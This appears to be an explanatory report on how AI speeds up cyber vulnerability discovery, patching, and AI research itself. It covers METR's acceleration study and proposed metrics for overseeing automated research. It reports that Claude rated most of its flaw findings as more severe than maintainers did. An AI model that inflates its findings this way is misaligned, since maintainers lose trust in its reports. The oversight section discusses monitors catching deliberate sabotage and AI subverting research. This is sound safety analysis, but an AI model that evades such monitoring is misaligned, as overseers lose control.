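AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But as Chan and colleagues point out, a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. A simple model shows why this difference grows as design gets faster. Suppose that a harmful technology takes $h$ years to design, that the protection against it takes $d$ years to design, and that making and delivering the protection takes another $m$ years. If work on both starts now, people are exposed for $d + m - h$ years, or not at all if that number is negative. If AI makes all design work $k$ times as fast, the exposure becomes

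$$E = m + \frac{d-h}{k}.$$

With $h = 4$, $d = 3$ and $m = 1$, the protection arrives just in time at today's pace. When design is ten times as fast for both sides, the harmful technology arrives after 0.4 years and the protection after 1.3, which leaves people exposed for about eleven months. As $k$ grows, the exposure approaches $m$, the full year of manufacturing and delivery.

The model favors the attacker by leaving out the slow physical work an attack requires. Somebody has to make a dangerous virus before it can spread, and safeguards such as DNA screening make that step slower and riskier. Defenders can also shorten $m$ by building vaccine factories early. Protections such as stockpiled masks and air filtration are even better, because they need no design work once an outbreak starts and work against many airborne microbes, including ones nobody has thought of.

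### A hundred thousand flaws

An attack on software needs no materials, so no supplier can inspect an order for them. Instead, those defending the target have to find the flaw and install a *patch*, a change to the program that removes it.

Organisations record newly disclosed security flaws in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 17,223 new entries for November 2026, up from 3,009 a year earlier. The total for the first eleven months of 2026 is about 106,000, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, though Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that some of it comes from organisations catching up on old records.

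Forecasters expected this but badly underestimated it. In February the international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams gave a median forecast of 59,000 flaws for the year and an upper bound of nearly 118,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). In June the forum raised its estimate to about 66,000. If December matches November, the year will end at about 123,000, above the upper bound. A company that hired enough people for the median forecast had prepared for the right kind of work but was short of staff by the autumn.

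Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that by mid-November VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its catalogue of those exploited in real attacks, about 1.4% of the number disclosed. That share has been stable, so the number of exploited flaws rises with the number disclosed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) puts the additions for the first half of the year at nearly 500, or about 80 a month. In June Help Net Security reported that the urgent part of the work was staying flat, but the remaining 860 or so additions came in the next four and a half months, at about 190 a month.

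Attackers are also getting faster. The median time from the publication of a flaw to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Clubic describes an extreme case in which one of VulnCheck's decoy systems recorded an attempt to exploit a supermarket refrigeration controller an hour and 40 minutes after its flaws appeared in the US database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing patches for the device in March, so owners can only keep it off the internet and replace it.

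### Why finding outruns fixing

Anthropic has used its models to search for flaws in *open-source* software, which anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. Its public dashboard counted 37,966 possible flaws as of 2 November, of which Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck, which found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the accompanying ledger and 4,866 reported but not marked as fixed. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the reported flaws.

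Anthropic's dashboard gives a higher count of 629 patched flaws, about 12% of those reported. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that this count includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. From late August to early November, the number marked as fixed in the ledger rose by only 15, while Anthropic's broader count rose from 421 to 629, roughly 100 a month. The broader count seems closer to what people want to know, although it doesn't show whether users installed the patches. Even at 100 a month, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458 flaws if no more were reported.

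Some of the backlog is new. More than half of the reports seem to have entered the ledger in the two months before the November count, and maintainers usually get about 90 days before the details of a flaw become public. A fairer test would count how many of the reports from one month had led to patches three or six months later.

Still, finding flaws will probably stay ahead of fixing them. A model can search a thousand projects at once, but for each flaw it reports, somebody has to reproduce the problem, decide whether an attacker could reach it, find the cause, write a fix that breaks nothing else, test it and release it. Much of this work depends on a few people who know the code, and Anthropic says even its outside reviewers can't keep up with its models.

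Weak reports make the shortage worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) describes 34 reports that Anthropic sent to curl, a data-transfer tool that an enormous number of other programs use. The project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor, and had nine left to assess. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of its findings are real, but that figure covers only the 6,376 that outside firms have checked, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers who asked for everything in bulk received thousands of unchecked reports, which they had to check themselves.

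The models also overstate how serious their findings are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Claude had rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. When nearly all reports are rated this high, the ratings do little to help maintainers decide which to handle first.

More careful reporting can help get flaws fixed. KIberblick runs its own AI-assisted search, in which people check every finding and attach a demonstration before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is small, KIberblick is describing its own service, and the same checking would slow Anthropic down a great deal. But repairs are limited by maintainers' time, so maintainers may well fix more flaws if they receive a hundred good reports than if they receive a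 thousand unchecked ones.

Large companies are doing much better. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Oracle patched 1,449 flaws in its July update, compared with 309 a year earlier. Google fixed 433 in a Chrome update, 401 of them found by its own staff. These companies own their code, employ the people who understand it, and can send patches directly to users. The growing gap between finding and fixing flaws is therefore mostly a problem of unpaid maintainers and abandoned devices, and funding can help with at least the first. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

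### What hurried patching costs

Defenders can respond to faster attackers by patching faster, but each patch also changes a working system. A security executive quoted in The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026) says emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and alter components that everything else depends on.

In November 2026 a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and several US government agencies. They should not all be blamed on AI. The evidence that hurried patching was the cause is strongest for the National Security Agency, where an internal network failed on 17 November. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the failure to patching after AI helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites.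 The agency mentioned only routine maintenance. Microsoft blamed a defect in a network fix it began installing in the summer, but didn't say what the fix was for.

Waiting is also dangerous, because attackers can study a patch to learn what it repairs and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Google reported in November that criminals now use AI for this.

Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws to patch, attackers will exploit 14 of them, and one hurried patch in 200 causes an outage. Rushing all 1,000 patches would cause about five outages. If the company can pick out 100 flaws that include 12 of the 14, it can rush only those patches, causing half an outage on average, and test the rest properly. Only the 14 is based on real exploitation rates, but the example shows how much good prioritisation can help. In June the US cybersecurity agency dropped its fixed patching deadlines and told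 organisations to start with flaws that attackers are already using and machines exposed to the internet. The second criterion is needed because, as with the refrigeration controllers, it may be too late to patch by the time anyone has evidence of an attack.

### Changing the order of arrival

Guards work better when they are in place before the danger. *Differential technology development*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002, means trying to bring protective technologies forward and delay harmful ones. In the model above, bringing the protection forward or delaying the harm by six months reduces exposure by six months, as long as there is exposure left to remove. This is true whatever the actual dates are, so a government can act without a precise forecast of timing.

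Different users can also be given the same technology at different times. A tool that finds software flaws can help a company fix them or a criminal exploit them, so Anthropic gave its strongest model to selected defenders first.

To bring protective technologies forward, someone has to predict which ones will be protective and against what, but the prediction can be general. People who build vaccine factories have to predict that there will be another dangerous virus, but not what its genome will be. This weakens the objection that the strategy needs the foresight it is supposed to replace. Croy made nearly the same complaint about Collingridge's advice to keep options open, and it has the same weakness.

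The objection is more serious when a technology's effect depends on what else exists. Automatic flaw-finding looks protective if the flaws are repaired quickly and dangerous if they are repaired slowly, so a planner who classifies it permanently will be wrong in one of those situations. The objection also counts more against delaying technologies than against bringing them forward. A city that installs air filters for a pandemic that never comes has wasted some money but has cleaner air. A government that delays a technology by mistake loses its benefits, which may include defences nobody had thought of. Justifying a delay therefore takes better evidence about the particular danger, whereas robust protections can be justified with only a rough idea of the kind of harm.

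### Does slow adoption give people time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products, and argue that adoption takes decades because people and organisations have to change how they work. Their main comparison is with electricity, where factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until their owners had rearranged the buildings and the work, which took about 40 years. In a follow-up that September, they explained that "normal" does not mean predictable, and that a large number of users is little evidence of how deeply a technology has changed their work.

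Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should invest mainly in *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and should be wary of restricting who may have powerful AI. Restrictions concentrate the technology in a few companies, leave fewer people working on defences, and fail badly if a model leaks. A model also often lacks the information to identify a harmful request, because the same email could be marketing or fraud. They would therefore put most of the defences at later steps, such as email filtering and software repair.

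Data from the first half of 2026 support them fairly well. Attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. Among all exploited flaws, the share that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. Garrity, who compiled these figures for VulnCheck, concluded that, so far, AI was more likely to help defenders than attackers. He later found that attackers had used only two of 442 flaws credited to Anthropic and took this as evidence that the company had exaggerated the danger. He may be right, but the number would also be low if defenders had repaired the flaws before attackers learned of them, which was the project's purpose.

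The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that purely digital innovations can skip most of the slow steps. An attack program that works against one copy of a web server works against all the unpatched copies, and whoever uses it has no factory to rearrange, staff to retrain or regulator to satisfy. Hospitals and supermarkets, which have to defend against such attacks, take months to install patches for the same reasons they take years to adopt AI, while a criminal can adopt a new tool in an afternoon. The argument that the economy will change slowly therefore shouldn't reassure us about attacks on software, and may be a reason to worry more about them.

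Resilience also requires people to survive the first incident and learn from it. This is usually possible with software, where a company can restore its data and repair the flaw. It is much harder with a contagious virus, so the case for restrictions is stronger in biology. The DNA screening described above is one such restriction, though it applies to orders rather than models. For software, restricting access to a model mainly gives people time to make repairs. That helps the makers of a browser who can fix 433 flaws in one update, but it does almost nothing for the owner of a refrigeration controller that will never get another patch.

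## How much AI systems speed up their own development

Restricting a model gives defenders time only until somebody builds an equally capable one, and AI systems now do much of the work of building the next model. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chan and colleagues define an *intelligence explosion* in a more measurable way, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

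People can now measure parts of how AI speeds up its own development, but the results seem to conflict. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff rated themselves about 12 times as productive with AI as without it, while an outside evaluator estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. A few months earlier, experts had rejected both papers that AI agents produced when left to do research alone.

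### A workforce that improves itself

Better AI systems can do more research tasks, and do them faster, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers. This larger workforce then produces still better AI systems.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large an AI research workforce could become. OpenAI has enough computers to generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day. On a set of AI research problems, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. Leading AI companies employ thousands. The calculation assumes AI systems that match human experts and cost no more to run than today's, and no such system exists yet.

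Better computer chips have long helped engineers design better chips. The feedback loop in AI development can be faster, because a company can use a better training method almost immediately, whereas a new chip needs a factory that takes years to build. AI systems could also eventually do nearly all of the research, while chip design tools left most of the work to people.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

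Let $A$ be the quality of AI software. It doubles when, for example, the same computers can run twice as many copies of an equally capable system. Chan and colleagues model its growth rate with the formula that MacAskill and Moorhouse used for technology as a whole:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = c\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}.$$

Here $L$ is research effort and $c$ is a constant. As before, $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers help, and $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

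Once AI does all the research, $L$ rises in proportion to $A$, because doubling the quality of the software doubles the number of researchers. The growth rate then varies as $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Suppose $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$. When $A$ doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.6}$, about 1.52, and the increased difficulty of finding ideas divides it by $2^{0.4}$, about 1.32. The growth rate rises by about 15% with each doubling. If $\beta$ is 0.8 instead, the increased difficulty divides the growth rate by 1.74, and it falls by about 13% with each doubling. After ten doublings, the growth rate is four times its starting value in the first case and a quarter of it in the second.

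The two cases differ in their *returns to research effort*, $r = \lambda/\beta$. Progress speeds up in the first, where $r$ is 1.5, and fades in the second, where $r$ is 0.75.

An $r$ below 1 means only that the acceleration doesn't sustain itself, though people sometimes treat it as a guarantee against an explosion. Suppose that full automation immediately makes progress ten times as fast, which requires a workforce 46 times as large if $\lambda = 0.6$. With $r = 0.75$, the pace then declines, but it returns to its old level only after the software has become 100,000 times better. If software quality was doubling every 4.5 months before automation, this takes about two and a half years. At the old pace, software would have become about 90 times better in the same period.

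### How good are the estimates of r?

The main estimates come from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report Ho and Whitfill's central values as between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three subfields because each value is above 1. But the 90% ranges are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last excludes values below 1.

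Averaging the three subfields gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. Each doubling of $A$ then raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for the effect of better software on training, and calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

That value of $\lambda$ is hard to believe. Economists normally assume that $\lambda$ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Chan and colleagues discuss the most likely explanation, which is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. For example, the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all current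 language models, helps a great deal in large training runs but relatively little in small ones.

This affects the speed of the acceleration as well as its direction. In the example with $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, $r$ is slightly higher than the average estimate implies, yet progress would take about 31 months to become ten times as fast. The speed depends on the difference between the exponents, while $r$ is their ratio, so planners need to know more than $r$.

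The data have other weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in a subfield, which misses contributions from neighbouring subfields. They measured quality by how efficiently developers can train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how efficiently a trained model runs. Economists have tested the formula mainly on industries that improve by a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether it holds when software efficiency doubles in months.

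The true $r$ could be higher than estimated, because most estimates ignore improvements made after pretraining and the model treats a more capable researcher as several ordinary ones. A brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could. On this evidence, $r$ is somewhat more likely to be above 1 than below, but the evidence is too weak to support a timetable.

### Four frictions

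Chan and colleagues list four things that could slow the loop. The model includes only one of them, diminishing returns, as $\beta$ and as any $\lambda$ below 1.

**Computing power.** Researchers have to test their ideas by training models. If 2 million AI researchers replaced 2,000 people and shared the same computers, each would have a thousandth of the computing power a person has now. Whether this matters depends on how large an experiment has to be. If a useful test always takes a fixed share of the computing that goes into the largest models, for example one hundredth, tests need more computing as those models grow, and the limited data suggest that software alone could not then produce explosive progress. More efficient software doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces the computing needed to train the largest models in the same proportion, and the tests have to keep pace with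 those models. If small tests can predict large results, as scaling laws do for pretraining loss, computing power limits progress much less. Training data could also run short, since the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support the present rate of progress beyond 2028. Testing is easier in AI research than in biology, because an agent can change a program and quickly measure whether the change helped.

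**Tasks that are hard to automate.** If AI makes a share $a$ of the work $k$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-a) + a/k}.$$

If 90% of the work on a project becomes 100 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes only about 9 times as fast. Speeding up that 90% even more can't take the project past 10 times. Davidson and others have found that automation could in principle overcome this limit if it spread fast enough through both software and hardware research. But nobody has good data on which tasks will remain unautomated.

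The longest training runs take three months or more, regardless of how many researchers a developer has. Developers can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run. More efficient training would also shorten the run needed to reach a given level of capability.

### The time each generation takes

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that the last friction deserves far more attention than it has had. In the standard model, whenever $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and $A$ becomes infinite at a definite date. With the average estimates above, that date comes about 19 months after full automation and two months after progress becomes ten times as fast. Hardly anyone believes this literally. It means that something the model leaves out must keep $A$ finite.

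Ord's candidate is the *generation time*, the time it takes to go once around the loop. If every generation takes three months, there are only four in a year, and four finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one, however large they are. If each generation instead takes half as long as the previous one (3 months, then 1.5, then 0.75 and so on), infinitely many generations would fit into six months. Even a small, fixed improvement per generation would then take $A$ to infinity. Ord concludes that growth of this kind is impossible unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero, and that a period of extreme acceleration would probably end when people or machines could not shorten the generation time any further.

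He also shows that progress can keep accelerating without ever reaching such a date. If $\dot A = A\log A$, for example, the growth rate itself rises without limit, yet $A$ remains finite at every moment. The usual formula can't produce this, because it allows only powers of $A$, so modellers who rely on it may mistake a property of the formula for a property of AI. (Ord uses the letter $r$ for $1+\lambda-\beta$ instead of $\lambda/\beta$, but both versions are above 1 in the same cases.)

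This is only somewhat reassuring in practice. If four generations of three months each improve the software by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16, the improvement stays finite, but the software is 1,024 times better at the end of the year. A fixed generation time does help with control, because a developer would still have four chances in the year to examine a new model before using it to build the next. However, each examination would have to deal with a larger jump than the one before, and Ord warns that large jumps take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately capable systems.

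### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, which METR staff studied from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. Anthropic also gave the team test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and staffing, records of code and AI use, and about 15 interviews with key employees.

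The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and the other evidence it saw, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprising if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

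Including unreleased models makes a considerable difference. As thezvi observes, someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had changed only once, with a jump at Mythos. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 for the acceleration, and adding the newer internal models raised it to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October, so the estimate depends quite heavily on a few recent results.

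The estimate also depends on how METR does the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. It seems fairly clear that there is some acceleration, but not how much.

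The cause of the acceleration is even less certain. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, and AI would be multiplying that by about 1.7. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not the explanation, but it thought that other factors besides AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

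Progress has accelerated this much before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best publicly known scores to April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models. AI still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code at the start of 2025, so it can hardly have caused the 2024 acceleration. A new training technique can evidently speed up progress as much. METR's 80% figure may well be right, but it is a judgement by people who saw the evidence, and readers can't derive it from the published numbers.

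### What the staff say

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's internal messaging system, employees gave a figure of 12 for the most capable internal model, about twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and because an improvement in one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

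The growth model illustrates the second problem. With $\lambda = 0.6$, a workforce 12 times as productive would make progress $12^{0.6}$, or about 4.4, times as fast. Doubling the speed of progress would take about 3.2 times the research effort. So even if nobody exaggerated, the polls and the benchmark scores would differ by a large factor. The remaining difference could come from exaggeration, a shortage of computing power, or time saved on work that didn't matter much.

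There is good reason to suspect that self-reported speedups are exaggerated. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence, because of its sample size, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. In a wider survey that METR ran, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work as of March 2026, compared with a factor of 1.3 a year before. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group (METR, 2026), perhaps because they had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

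Counting output avoids the problem of self-assessment, but the amount of code is an imperfect measure of research. Anthropic said that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared programs as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this is not eight times as much research, but that standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumes that a line of code is as valuable and as concise as before, which is doubtful when a machine can write lines with so little effort, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

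### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measurements and details of the bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Partway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

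Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could give others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. The concern about a roadmap is serious, because a detailed explanation of why AI research is accelerating is itself an innovation that competitors could use. But that is only a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, and a second group of experts could have examined the evidence in confidence.

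The missing details matter most for forecasting. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, which would suggest that at least some of the frictions are weak for now. But it was not confident in this final assessment. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project as it received more information, and outsiders cannot find out what led to those changes.

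### What AI does at the companies

The companies' own figures measure how much work AI does, not how fast the work as a whole is going. AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. If Anthropic is also merging eight times as much code as before, AI is writing more than six times as much as people used to write in total. Most of that must be additional code rather than a replacement for what people wrote, and some of it is probably code that nobody would previously have thought worth writing.

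A better indicator is the share of research and engineering work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic puts this at 26% in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If this is a share of working time, and AI gave no help with the other 74%, research could go at most 1.35 times as fast under the formula for partial automation. METR's doubling would then mean that AI also speeds up the work that people still direct. This matches METR's interviews, in which Anthropic's staff said the acceleration came mainly from AI assistance, with only early signs of important contributions that AI made on its own.

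*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For a three-hour task, a 46% chance of success saves 1.38 hours on average, so delegating saves time only if explaining the task and checking the result take less than that. If those take half an hour in total, a researcher spends an average of 2.1 hours on the task instead of 3. If they take an hour and a half, delegating is slower than doing the work oneself. The gain therefore depends on this added time as well as on the success rate. The success rate also varies between kinds of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

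### How a doubled pace fits with rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis and colleagues, is the best evidence that AI cannot yet carry out AI research and development alone. In that July 2026 experiment, both of the agents' papers were rejected. Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method supports the same conclusion. However, an automated research system has produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop attached to a leading conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

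The agents in the July experiment did all of the engineering, including writing the code and running the experiments, but they were weak at deciding what would count as a convincing answer. At Anthropic and OpenAI, people make that judgement. A researcher there can choose a promising idea, have an agent build and run the test, discard a bad result and try again the same afternoon. The doubled pace is consistent with the rejected papers because it comes from people and AI working together, whereas AI produced the papers without that help.

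METR's estimate is about well-specified tasks, like those in benchmarks, which models can practise during training with automatic scoring. Progress may have doubled on these tasks and risen much less on open-ended research. In that case, AI would be improving fastest at the part of AI research that it already does well.

People disagree most about what comes next. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), writing for herself and not for METR, says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Chan and colleagues extrapolate the recent growth in time horizons and estimate that in mid-2028 AI systems will automate research projects that take a person months. Both forecasts depend on whether the present doubling is the start of a self-reinforcing process or a one-time gain from useful coding agents, and one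 year of data is too little to tell which.

The formula for partial automation shows why the remaining human work matters so much to this disagreement. If AI took almost no time on the tasks it could do, automating half of the work would double the pace, automating 75% would quadruple it, and automating 90% would make it ten times as fast. Automating the last few tasks would therefore speed up the work most, unless a shortage of computing power or the length of a training run limited the pace by then. Those last tasks may include judging what is worth trying and whether the answer is any good. The rejected papers suggest that in July AI could not yet make these judgments well enough, but they give little indication of how long that will last.

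## Watching for acceleration: indicators, thresholds and outside auditors

Nobody knows when AI systems will be able to take over the last parts of AI research, so companies and governments need ways to notice it as it happens. They can look for signs that AI is doing more of the work, that progress is speeding up, and that people are losing track of what the systems do. Nearly all the evidence is inside a few companies, so choosing who collects and sees it matters as much as choosing what to measure.

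### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) defines oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. A manager who approves every change an agent proposes without understanding any of them is not overseeing the research. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. A company may have enough experts and monitoring tools to close this gap but leave it open because using them takes time and money.

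Automation can narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can watch them continuously, which human staff would not accept. If agents do the routine coding, researchers have more time to check results. But automation also produces more work to check, and some of it may be harder to follow. Researchers who no longer write the code lose the familiarity that helps them spot mistakes, and the company may decide it needs fewer of them.

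Human review can fall behind even while the AI improves. Suppose that agents make 1,000 changes to a company's code each month, that 4% of the changes contain a defect, and that reviewers examine every change and catch three-quarters of the defects. Ten defects get through. A year later the agents make 8,000 changes a month and only 2% are defective, but the reviewers have time to examine just half of them. They still catch three-quarters of the defects in the changes they examine, which is 60 of the 160 total. The other 100 get through, ten times as many as a year earlier.

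### Fourteen things to measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Many of them bear on more than one question:

| Metric | Automation | Pace | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI's scores on AI research tasks | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 2. Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3. Tests of whether monitors catch deliberate sabotage | | | ✓ |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | | | ✓ |
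| 5. Fall in the computing needed to reach a given score | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 6. Staff estimates of how much AI helps them | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 7. AI use in high-stakes decisions | ✓ | | ✓ |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | ✓ | | ✓ |
| 9. Retrospective checks for defects in AI's work | | | ✓ |
| 10. Incidents in which AI subverted real research | | | ✓ |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
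| 12. How computing is divided among activities | ✓ | | |
| 13. Computing's share of research spending | ✓ | | |
| 14. What AI may do without human approval | ✓ | | ✓ |

To measure AI use in high-stakes decisions, a company would add a short questionnaire to its approval process for decisions such as starting a large training run, dividing computing power between teams or releasing a model. Staff would record whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged, or raised a concern that changed the outcome. They would also record how anyone checked its contribution. The answers could reveal that people had begun to rubber-stamp the AI's suggestions. However, staff may play down the AI's part to protect their reputations, and the form doesn't show whether the decision was good. It also misses the thousands of small choices agents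 make that no manager would think to list, which together could matter more than the listed decisions.

To measure how researchers spend their time, software would classify their on-screen activity, such as writing code, designing an experiment, directing an agent or reviewing its output. A large shift from doing the work to directing and reviewing it would be strong evidence of automation, and the hours spent reviewing measure oversight fairly directly. However, the software can't record time spent thinking on a walk or distinguish close reading from idle scrolling. If reviewing falls from ten hours a week to five, the tools may have improved or people may have stopped reading. Staff may also object to having their screens monitored all day.

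Retrospective checks come closest to measuring the gap directly. The company takes a random sample of finished AI work (code changes, analyses of experiments, logs of training runs that AI monitored) and looks for defects, recording how serious each one is, when it was found and what review the work had received. This is fairly easy for code, but experts may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis, and a mistake may not be found for years.

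The check also misses defects that no reviewer finds, but a second reviewer can help estimate how many there are. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 defects in a sample and another, working separately, finds 20, including 10 that the first also found. The second reviewer found a third of the first one's defects. If she found a third of all the defects, there are about 60. The two reviewers found 40 between them, so about 20 are still undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same defects, as two copies of one AI model probably would.

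The share of spending on computing comes from ordinary accounts:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{computing costs for research}}{\text{all research spending}} \times 100.$$

As AI replaces human work, money should move from salaries to computing. A company that spends \$6 billion on computing, \$2 billion on staff and \$2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 60%. But if computing becomes 50% more expensive, the capital share rises to 69% without any automation. One huge training run would also raise the share.

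A change in any one of these measures can have a harmless explanation, which the other measures help to test. If the capital share rises, records of how the company uses its computers show whether it spent the money on a big training run or on running agents. If it spent the money on agents and researchers also spend less time reviewing, retrospective checks can show whether the agents' work needs less review. If the checks find more serious defects than before, and the questionnaires show AI steering bigger decisions, few harmless explanations remain.

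Even the full set of metrics gives little advance warning, because most of them record automation that has already happened. They could also barely change when it matters most. In the simplest model of partial automation, where AI does its share of the work almost instantly, a rise of only five percentage points, from 90% to 95% automation, doubles the pace of research. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies, which would collect most of the data themselves, might understate automation for fear that governments would intervene.

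### Deciding in advance what counts as too fast

A metric is more useful if somebody has decided beforehand what to do when it reaches a certain value. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI research in their safety policies, but they measure different things.

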